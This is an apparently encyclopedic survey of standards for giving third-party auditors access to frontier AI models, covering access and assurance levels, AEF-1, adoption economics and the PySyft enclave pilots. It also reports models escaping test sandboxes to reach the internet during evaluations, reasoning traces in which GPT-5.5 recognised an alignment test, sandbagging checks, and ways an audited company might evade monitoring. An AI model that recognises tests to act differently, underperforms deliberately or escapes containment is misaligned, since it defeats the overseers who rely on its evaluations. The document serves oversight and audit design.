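# Adoption of shared interoperability standards for third-party AI audit access

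## What shared access standards are and why adoption is hard

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, and often of the company that built it (the developer), against a stated standard or claim. A third-party auditor is a person or organization outside the developer who conducts an audit. Auditors who mainly test models are usually called evaluators. The developer holds nearly everything an auditor wants to examine, including the model, its data and internal records. Audit access is whatever part of this the developer lets the auditor see, query or run, together with the time to examine it.

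Most developers grant auditors access one agreement at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators got no more access than an ordinary user. Evaluations typically ran under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public could rarely see. An interoperability standard would replace those contracts with a shared specification, so that any auditor could work with any developer without a new arrangement.

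### What an auditor needs to see

Much of what an auditor needs lies outside the model. Brundage and colleagues list records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, and interviews with staff about anything not written down. Auditors also need time and their own computing power to run tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or re-run the ones that failed.

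How much access an audit requires depends on the question it is meant to answer, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). An auditor may need only an application's inputs and outputs to determine whether it has discriminated unlawfully, but may need much more access to assess what damage a criminal could do with a large language model.

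The field describes access to the model itself with three terms borrowed from software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defined for AI. Under black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This can prove that a model will do something, such as produce working code for a cyberattack, but not that it won't. There are far too many possible prompts to test, and a refusal may come from a safety filter placed in front of the model rather than from the model itself. The auditor cannot tell which unless the developer switches the filter off.

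Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. A common example is log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next fragment of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has a little under a 10 percent chance of seeing that answer. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can calculate the one-in-10,000 figure from a single pass. However, the figure applies only to that prompt and doesn't show how a little further training would change the model. Log-probabilities also carry a risk for the developer, since Charnock and colleagues report that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

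With white-box access, an auditor can see and modify everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). The auditor can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it had seemed to lack. But fine-tuning does not show where the ability came from. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor with only white-box access cannot examine the training data, source code or development methods. That requires what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, data and the results of the developer's own tests.

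Researchers define "grey-box" and "white-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and call it white-box only when the auditor also changes the training objective. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore permit fine-tuning or rule it out, depending on whose definition the lawyers had in mind. Several groups have proposed numbered scales of access levels, partly to resolve this ambiguity.

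Papers also differ on how much access an audit should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. These positions are compatible, but they present a tradeoff for anyone drafting a standard. A standard that required only black-box access would be the easiest to sign, but it would leave out the tests that developers are most reluctant to allow.

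### The four layers of a standard

A standard for audit access can cover any of four layers. The first is the technical interface that the auditor's software uses to reach the model. A standard for this layer would specify which commands the interface accepts, what it returns, and how many queries it allows per hour. If developers shared an interface, an auditor could write a set of tests once and run it on all of their models.

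Shared data formats govern how developers lay out the material they hand over, such as system logs, test results and descriptions of training data, so that the same entry means the same thing at every company. AI developers are far from this consistency. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes incomplete documentation and a lack of standard audit tools and metrics. It also says that developers who work on several projects at once tend to regard record-keeping as optional.

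Legal terms set out what the auditor may examine and publish, how the auditor may store and use the material, and who is liable for a leak. They protect the auditor as well as the developer. NTIA counts claims for copyright infringement or breach of contract among the main risks to outside researchers, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who fears a lawsuit after an honest but damaging report. The last layer, procedures for vetting and reporting, determines who counts as a fit auditor, what form the findings take, when the developer may correct factual errors in a draft, and who settles disputes.

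Agreement on one layer does little for the others, partly because different people have to agree. Engineers can settle an interface among themselves, but liability needs lawyers and insurers, and vetting needs security staff. The law also takes some decisions away from the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor can't use a well-designed fine-tuning interface if the contract forbids fine-tuning, and a contract that grants access to training records helps little if nobody outside the company can decipher them.

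### Endorsed, implemented, routine

"Adoption" is a loose term, and an announcement of support is easily mistaken for it, so it helps to distinguish three grades: endorsed, implemented and routine. A standard is endorsed when organisations that would have to use it support it publicly. It is implemented once a developer has given an auditor access under it at least once. It is routine when developers and auditors use it as a matter of course, without renegotiating access each time.

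Some grades of adoption are much harder to reach than others. Endorsement takes only a signature, and a pilot can be done with goodwill and a few weeks of some engineers' time. Routine use needs a budget and a reason to continue after the pilot's champions have changed jobs. Different layers of a standard can also be at different grades. For example, the interface may be in daily use while the legal terms exist only as a template. The evidence that Brundage and colleagues gathered suggests that routine use of a common standard for access to non-public information was still some way off at the end of 2025.

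### What a common standard would save

The practical case for a standard is that it reduces the number of connections developers and auditors need. If 6 developers and 10 auditors make a separate arrangement for every pair, they need 6 × 10 = 60 arrangements. If each of them connects once to a common standard, they need 6 + 10 = 16 connections. The gap widens as the field grows, because an eleventh auditor would need six new arrangements without the standard and one connection with it.

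This comparison overstates the standard's advantage in two ways. First, a connection that has to serve everybody may well cost more than a single agreement. In this example, the standard is cheaper only if a connection costs less than 3.75 times as much as an agreement (60 ÷ 16). Second, the figure of 60 assumes that every auditor works with every developer, which is far from true. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. If each of the 6 developers worked with just two auditors, there would be only 12 agreements to replace, fewer than the 16 connections. Today's companies and auditors would therefore pay to build the standard, but much of the saving would come only once audits are common.

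A shared access standard would do little to reduce the cost of the audit itself. Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards to cut the time that companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms, but someone would still have to do the testing, and the developer would still have to provide staff to support it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more.

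### Why an industry may fail to agree

Economists worked out in the 1980s how an industry can fail to adopt a standard that would benefit it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) studied goods that become more valuable to each user as more people use them, a property now generally called a network effect. The effect is direct for telephones and indirect for personal computers, whose buyers benefit when others buy the same kind because programmers write more software for popular machines. A developer choosing an access standard is in much the same position as the computer buyer, because the more developers adopt a standard, the more auditors will build tools and train staff for it.

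In their model, a customer is willing to pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's basic worth to that customer and v(y) is the value added by a network of expected size y. The added value rises with the size of the network, but at a decreasing rate. Customers have to choose before they know how large each network will be, so when rival products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead to several different outcomes, each confirming the expectations that produced it. For example, a firm may dominate a market simply because buyers expected it to.

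A small game with invented numbers shows the same mechanism in audit access. Each of 6 developers decides whether to adopt a standard. An adopter loses 10 points and gains 3 for every other developer that adopts. A developer that doesn't adopt scores 0.

| Other developers adopting | Gain | Cost | Net result of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
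| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

A developer gains from adopting the standard only if at least four of the other five adopt it too. If all six adopt, each gains 5 and none has a reason to leave. If none adopts, a developer that adopted alone would lose 10, so nobody does. Both outcomes are stable, even though the group is better off by 30 in the first. When the developers decide at the same time, the result depends on what they believe about one another. Adopting is worthwhile for a developer that thinks each of the other five has a better than two-in-three chance of adopting.

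Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard could trap an industry in an inferior one when a better alternative was available. They found that this could not happen if the firms had complete information and identical preferences. The game suggests why, if the developers move in turn and can see earlier moves. The last developer will join if at least four others already have. The fifth knows this, the fourth can predict what the fifth will do, and so on back to the first, which can adopt confident that the rest will follow. This reasoning fails without complete information, because a first mover that is unsure whether its rivals want the standard as much as it does may end up paying for adoption alone. Farrell and Saloner called an industry's failure to move in such conditions "excess inertia".

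Adoption is even harder when a new standard must replace an existing system. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains that the switch has to be gradual and that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility. For AI audits, the existing system consists of signed contracts and the tools each company has built around them, and the first developer to change may have to run both systems for a while. The paper also identifies the opposite danger, excess momentum, which arises because adopters of the new standard leave users of the old one stranded. Agreeing too quickly would also be risky in auditing, where methods are still changing; Brundage and colleagues warn against standardisation that locks in immature practices.

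*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four routes to compatibility: firms can choose independently, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters that translate between incompatible systems. Converters are attractive because they do not require everyone's consent, but they offer auditors rather little because the developer controls the access. An auditor can write software that translates between public interfaces, but that software cannot produce log-probabilities that a developer declines to release.

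Any participant can veto a jointly adopted standard. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with good reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility, even where society as a whole would gain from it, because a common standard lets rivals take some of their customers. Suppose that a standard costs each of two firms 4, and that it brings the larger firm 1 and the smaller firm 9. Together they would gain 10 at a cost of 8, but the larger firm would lose 3, so it blocks the standard. If the smaller firm pays the larger one 4, both come out ahead by 1. A developer that customers already trust may likewise have little reason to want a shared standard that lets a less familiar competitor prove it is equally safe.

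### When a developer does not want cheap access

All of this assumes that developers want easier audit access, and some may not. Easier access is likely to make audits more frequent and more thorough, and a good audit may uncover something the developer would rather keep quiet. If the expected loss from this is 6 for each adopter, adoption yields 15 − 10 − 6 = −1 even when everyone else has joined, and "none adopt" becomes the only stable outcome. Better communication between developers cannot help, because they no longer want universal adoption.

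No one adopts even if only two of the six developers face the loss. Those two stay out whatever the others do, so each of the four willing developers can count on at most three fellow adopters. That gain of 9 does not cover the cost of 10, so they stay out too.

There is some evidence that developers are reluctant to give auditors access. Casper and colleagues report that companies have lobbied to limit it. They cite Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, which they call unsubstantiated. Brundage and colleagues expect some developers to see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They add that market pressure is weaker on a company such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize selling to the business customers who might insist on an audit. If only the more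 responsible developers submit to audits, they take on a burden that their rivals avoid.

However, an audit can catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident, and a good result may help a company win government contracts. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires, and infer that the benefits may outweigh the costs. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. A company's willingness to be assessed under those conditions is weak evidence that it would accept a standard giving any accredited auditor deep access on terms the company did not set.

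Developers also have legitimate security concerns. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a leaked account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. These concerns make developers' motives hard to judge, because a developer that refuses deep access for fear of the findings can cite the risk of leaks, just as one that really fears leaks would. Secure enclaves may eventually help outsiders tell the two apart. These are sealed areas of a processor where code runs on data that the machine's operator cannot read, and the better such protections work, the less a developer can cite leaks as a reason to refuse access.

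## Voluntary access standards from evaluators and AI companies

Between August 2025 and May 2026, evaluators, academics and AI companies published several nonbinding documents about outside access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The evaluators and academics wrote mostly about what developers should provide, while the companies focused mostly on how to test models well once a developer allows it.

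### AEF-1: minimum conditions for an independent evaluation

The closest thing to a common standard is the AI Evaluator Forum's *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) groups AEF-1's conditions into four categories: technical access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods.

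Under AEF-1, the depth of technical access depends on the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". At a minimum, evaluators can put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they can also see its internals. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to do so too, since otherwise they would be testing a safer product than the one on sale. The developer should also share relevant background, such as the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), information about the training data, its own test results and any weaknesses it knows about.

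AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment.

Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The methods must also be transparent, so that readers can judge the findings. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a companion standard for what developers should disclose about dangerous-capability tests in their reports on new models. Five of STREAM's eight authors also worked on AEF-1.

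AEF-1 relies heavily on words like "sufficient" and "adequate". Charnock and colleagues object that it indicates which kinds of access might be enough without explaining concretely when each is necessary. The vagueness does keep the text from going out of date each time someone invents a new test. But a developer and an evaluator could both sign up to AEF-1 and still disagree about whether a week is sufficient. They would still have to negotiate, though from a better starting point.

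AEF-1 has 26 authors, led by Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce. At least 15 of them worked for evaluators, auditing bodies or research centres around that time, including METR, SecureBio, Epoch AI, GovAI and Stanford, and 12 also co-wrote the paper on frontier auditing by Brundage and colleagues. These supporters come from the side that would use the access, but adoption depends on the AI companies that would grant it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards efforts in which the company takes part, including the new Appia Foundation but not the AI Evaluator Forum.

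### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues supply the detail that AEF-1 leaves out by defining three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies what the evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how much time it has for the evaluation. Each level also includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, to copies saved during training and to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the ability to switch safety filters off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; safeguards and how well they perform; the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
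| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; control over how the model selects its output; the filters' responses | Tool and run-time settings; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full view and control of the internals; fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct testing of the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

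The paper suggests AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and AL2 for a significant jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result of the evaluation. As of January 2026, the paper considered AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies. AL3 was still experimental because no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

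AL1 is more demanding than its label, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. It lets evaluators query a model without safety training and turn off its filters, which no ordinary customer can do. It also requires that they get 20 business days, roughly four times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper is not quite consistent about time, because it describes AL1 evaluators as having too little to design or re-run tests, yet gives them the same 20 days as AL2 evaluators.

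Charnock and colleagues treat access, information and time separately because a shortage of one limits the value of the others. Extensive internal test results are little use to an evaluator who has only a week and no time to read them. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule, but some shortages cannot be offset. An evaluator limited to queries may never find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, even with the complete training dataset.

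Companies may also mix levels, for instance by offering AL2 model access with AL1 information. This makes the scheme easier to use but its labels less informative. An evaluation with fine-tuning, a system prompt and five working days doesn't fit any single level, yet a developer could still advertise it as "AL2 model access". For the label to be useful, a contract or published report would need to state all three dimensions.

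### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to interpret the word "appropriate" in the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but does not specify which kinds of access these require.

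Charnock and colleagues match the three phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order, and acknowledge that others may disagree with this reading. They also caution that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not guarantee that a company complies with the Code.

The Code defines "best practice" by what model providers already accept, which makes it an unreliable basis for a minimum. Charnock and colleagues conclude that signatories probably have to offer black-box access before release, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon appear to do so. If those companies all gave less access, the same reasoning would produce a lower minimum. Companies that would rather not give access have a mild incentive to keep common practice limited.

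The Code is firmer on time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, regardless of companies' current practice. Other parts of AL1 rest on inference. For example, the Code gives outside evaluators access to the least-safeguarded versions of a model for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same versions before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. A developer could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret than a released one.

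### Assurance levels measure something else

Brundage and colleagues published a different scale in the same month. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The audit covers the company as well as its models.

| Level | Typical length | Main sources of evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; written statements by the company; some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
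| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

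An auditor at AAL-1 largely accepts the company's statements as true, while an auditor at AAL-4 assumes that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

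A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. Suppose an evaluator gets everything in AL3 for one model and spends six weeks on it. It may learn a great deal about that model, but without interviewing staff or seeing how the company allocates its computing power, it cannot tell whether engineers are using a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The evaluation would reach AAL-1 at most, because AAL-2 takes months and requires evidence about the organisation that the access levels do not cover.

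The two scales also treat logits differently. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores used to calculate a model's log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues classify logits as grey-box access and put log-probabilities in AL2. A company that offered exactly AL1 would therefore fall short of the access that Brundage and colleagues consider typical for AAL-1, their lowest level, even though Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both papers.

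The two scales could be used together, with an access level in the contract to fix what the developer provides and an assurance level in the published findings so readers know how far to rely on them. Neither scale would replace AEF-1's condition on autonomy, because an evaluator with full white-box access is not independent if the developer can rewrite its conclusions.

### What the developers' documents commit them to

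The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published *Third-Party Assessments* in August 2025. The report describes three jobs for outsiders: checking a developer's own tests, testing the model by independent methods, and lending expertise that the developer lacks. It also lists the qualities of a good assessment, including "appropriate access", which balances security against the assessor's need for information. It recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that the developer protect training data and model weights.

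In principle, the minimum access necessary to answer a question, which is the Forum's standard, ought to be the same as the sufficient access that AEF-1 calls for. The two differ on who decides what that access is. Under AEF-1, the evaluator controls the scope and methods, and the access has to fit them. In the Forum's account, developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the schedule and depth to the company.

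The Forum also hedges its guidance on specific kinds of access. For an open-ended assessment, a representative version of the model and existing documentation "may be sufficient", and a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". Company staff can carry out such an assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the teams doing the main testing. The Forum states that its report describes what member companies do or are considering, and that prescribed standards do not yet exist. It leaves appropriate access levels for future work.

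Individual companies have made similarly conditional promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to work with outsiders to test its safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants it and if high-quality testing is available. The company could keep this promise without ever giving an outside evaluator access. The review scored the company's framework at 25 percent for having third parties replicate its evaluations.

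OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific, but mostly covers the evaluators' work. OpenAI wants evaluators' reports to state what claim a test supports, which system they tested, how much computing they used, and how they checked for distortions, such as the model having already seen the answers. OpenAI offers advice on drawing out a model's full abilities. It also provides reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate thinking, where evaluators need them to assess deception or deliberate underperformance. METR and Apollo Research have used such traces since GPT-5. OpenAI sets no minimum for access or time.

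Yet the playbook contains some of the best evidence for having minimums. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a cyberattack exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. An evaluator with the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, and the model answered correctly anyway. But its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 percent of the samples, which made the result less reassuring. Apollo could not have reported that figure from the answers alone. If results depend this much on budget and traces, a standard for trustworthy reports also needs rules about what the developer must supply.

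### Signs of use

Some parts of the proposed standards are already in use, though companies and evaluators don't call them by the standards' names. AL1 includes reasoning traces and the kind of assurance OpenAI gave METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. It also includes testing without cyber filters, which the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with the British and American government institutes, giving them several versions of their safety filters and details of how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues cite this as evidence for AL2.

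Researchers have also applied the standards to completed audits and evaluations. Brundage and colleagues class METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Adan and colleagues compared eight AI evaluations involving African evaluators with AEF-1 and found that none documented all of its minimum conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. The two that came closest, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, were limited by funding, not by a provider. AEF-1 is useful here because it shows which condition failed. It is less useful for judging whether an evaluator can keep working, since Adan and colleagues point out that temporary access can be enough for one evaluation but leave the evaluator without access to the next model.

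None of this amounts to implementation. Evidence of implementation would be a contract that granted access under one of the standards, or a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) that named AEF-1 and listed which conditions the company had met. OpenAI's playbook and its account of its standards work mention neither AEF-1 nor the two scales. Researchers still cite AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) refers to Version 1, which the Forum last updated on 4 December 2025.

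The number of documents may slow adoption. A developer seeking a common standard could choose between AEF-1, two sets of levels and, since July 2026, best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes. These serve different purposes, but each company still has to guess which one its rivals and auditors will adopt. Moving first could also put a company at a disadvantage, since extending testing from one week to four might delay its release by three weeks while its competitors faced no such delay.

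### The case for leaving access to developers

Developers have reasonable grounds for wanting discretion. The model could leak, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without safety training. Protecting against these risks takes staff with the right experience, whom a company may not have or may need elsewhere. A longer evaluation may also end up testing something different from what the company releases, if engineers keep changing the model during the 20 days. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

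The security argument grew stronger in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries and reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by two outside partners. The evaluators were using configurations with reduced safeguards, which evaluators often need to measure a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing, including how it agrees the scope, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other AI companies to improve shared practice.

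These incidents raise a different concern from trade secrets because they could harm people outside both the developer and the evaluator. They also reveal a gap in the access levels, which specify what the developer provides but not how the evaluator must contain it. However, the incidents are a poor argument for shallower access. One evaluator had misconfigured a test environment that it meant to isolate, and the other had deliberately enabled internet access. Better containment would address both problems, and a common standard could require it of every evaluator.

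Charnock and colleagues answer the other objections mainly with measures from established industries. An evaluator can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or read sensitive papers in a supervised room. Temporary accounts can expire when the work ends, and a single liaison can reduce the burden on staff. Charnock and colleagues conclude only that these measures can "likely" contain the risks, and their evidence comes from other fields rather than from a record of deep AI audits. To address models that change during testing, Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deploys.

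Security measures can also give the developer too much control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on each session, but warns that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. It also recommends that the contract set out access rights clearly, so that a developer cannot easily restrict access during a review or block follow-up on a worrying finding. Some disputes are inevitable because nobody can foresee everything an evaluator will need. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for these. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, so that the refusal counts against the company in the findings.

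### Legal safe harbours

An evaluator with good access may still hesitate to use it because they fear a lawsuit or, as Adan and colleagues note, losing that access. A safe harbour is a promise, in a contract or a law, that people who test a system in good faith will not face such penalties. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a joint workshop with MIT and Princeton highlighted the need for legal protections alongside standardised evaluation practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats safe harbour as one of the main subjects an access agreement should cover.

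Unconditional protection could allow a careless auditor to escape responsibility for harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "targeted" safe harbours, available only to auditors who comply with established best practices. Voluntary standards could define those practices, which would give the standards a practical use they currently lack. If following a recognised standard brought legal protection, evaluators would have a strong reason to follow it and developers would know what conduct to expect.

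A developer can offer some of this protection on its own by agreeing not to sue evaluators or close their accounts, but it cannot waive anyone else's claims. If a test damages an outsider's website, the owner could still sue the evaluator, so protection against such claims would require legislation.

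## Shared software for confidential audits: the PySyft pilots

Even when a developer and an evaluator agree on access, usually either the developer has to share its confidential model or the evaluator has to share its confidential test questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, develops PySyft, a free software library that lets two organisations run a test together without seeing each other's material. Two online platforms tried it in 2023, Anthropic in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2026. Any developer and any evaluator could in principle use it, so PySyft is a candidate for the technical layer of an access standard.

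### Two sets of secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information that the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when both pairs overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

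The first overlap can include the model's weights, architecture and training data. The second arises because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The developer has no real need for the evaluator's questions, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which reveals them.

Leaked questions can spoil a test, since a model trained on them may score well without the ability or caution that the test measures. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google tests, cites work by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. Evaluators may want to hide their methods too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests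 from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and whose emission controls underperformed the rest of the time.

Most outside evaluators access a model through an interface the developer runs, so the developer could record everything they type. Some developers promise "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether the promise covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

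More recent events support their caution. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported privacy failures in November 2026 at several companies that run models for customers. Some involved requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, then removed 125 of their services from its zero-retention list. This shows that a contractual promise can fail, though not that a frontier developer has ever read an evaluator's questions.

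Secrecy also has a drawback. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

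### How an enclave evaluation works

The 2024 and 2026 pilots ran inside secure enclaves. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a new temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's operator can't read it.

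Users need attestation as well as encryption, because encryption doesn't show what the software inside the enclave will do with their data. Attestation is the chip's signed proof of what code is running. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The user sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing the fingerprints and that number, which proves the report is fresh. The user releases data only if every fingerprint matches the software the parties agreed on.

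A fingerprint is meaningful only if someone can connect it to readable code. Ideally, outsiders can build the software from its public source and get an identical result, so that even one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

PySyft adds a procedure for two parties who do not fully trust each other. The 2026 version has seven steps:

1. The developer and evaluator agree to run a test. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its questions and test code.
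2. One party rents and starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party requests the signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange fake versions of the model or questions to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any sensitive passages redacted.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
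7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose in advance, or to both.

The redactions in the fifth step are the hardest part to make safe. Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances could inspect a small program together, send it their balances and read the answer. This works if both can read all the code. But a developer's code for running its model and an evaluator's code for scoring it may each contain trade secrets. A companion tool called syft-restrict therefore lets the evaluator approve code it cannot read. It checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out.

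An enclave reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but not to zero. Trask and colleagues say the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. The guarantee would also fail if the chip's secrets leaked or the approved software had a serious flaw. Researchers have broken earlier secure hardware in several ways, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signals such as timing.

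### Platform data for outside researchers, 2023

PySyft's first pilots with online platforms grew out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online services formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Its members wanted outsiders to be able to study how recommendation algorithms spread extremist content. The pilots did not use an enclave or secret test questions. *OpenMined*, a case study that the nonprofit of the same name supplied to the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques, describes the first phase, which ended on 11 November 2023.

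Dailymotion and LinkedIn each loaded a PySyft server with logs of how users had interacted with their recommendation systems. Four outside researchers sent queries to the servers and received results without ever seeing the logs. Health researchers query hospital records through a similar arrangement.

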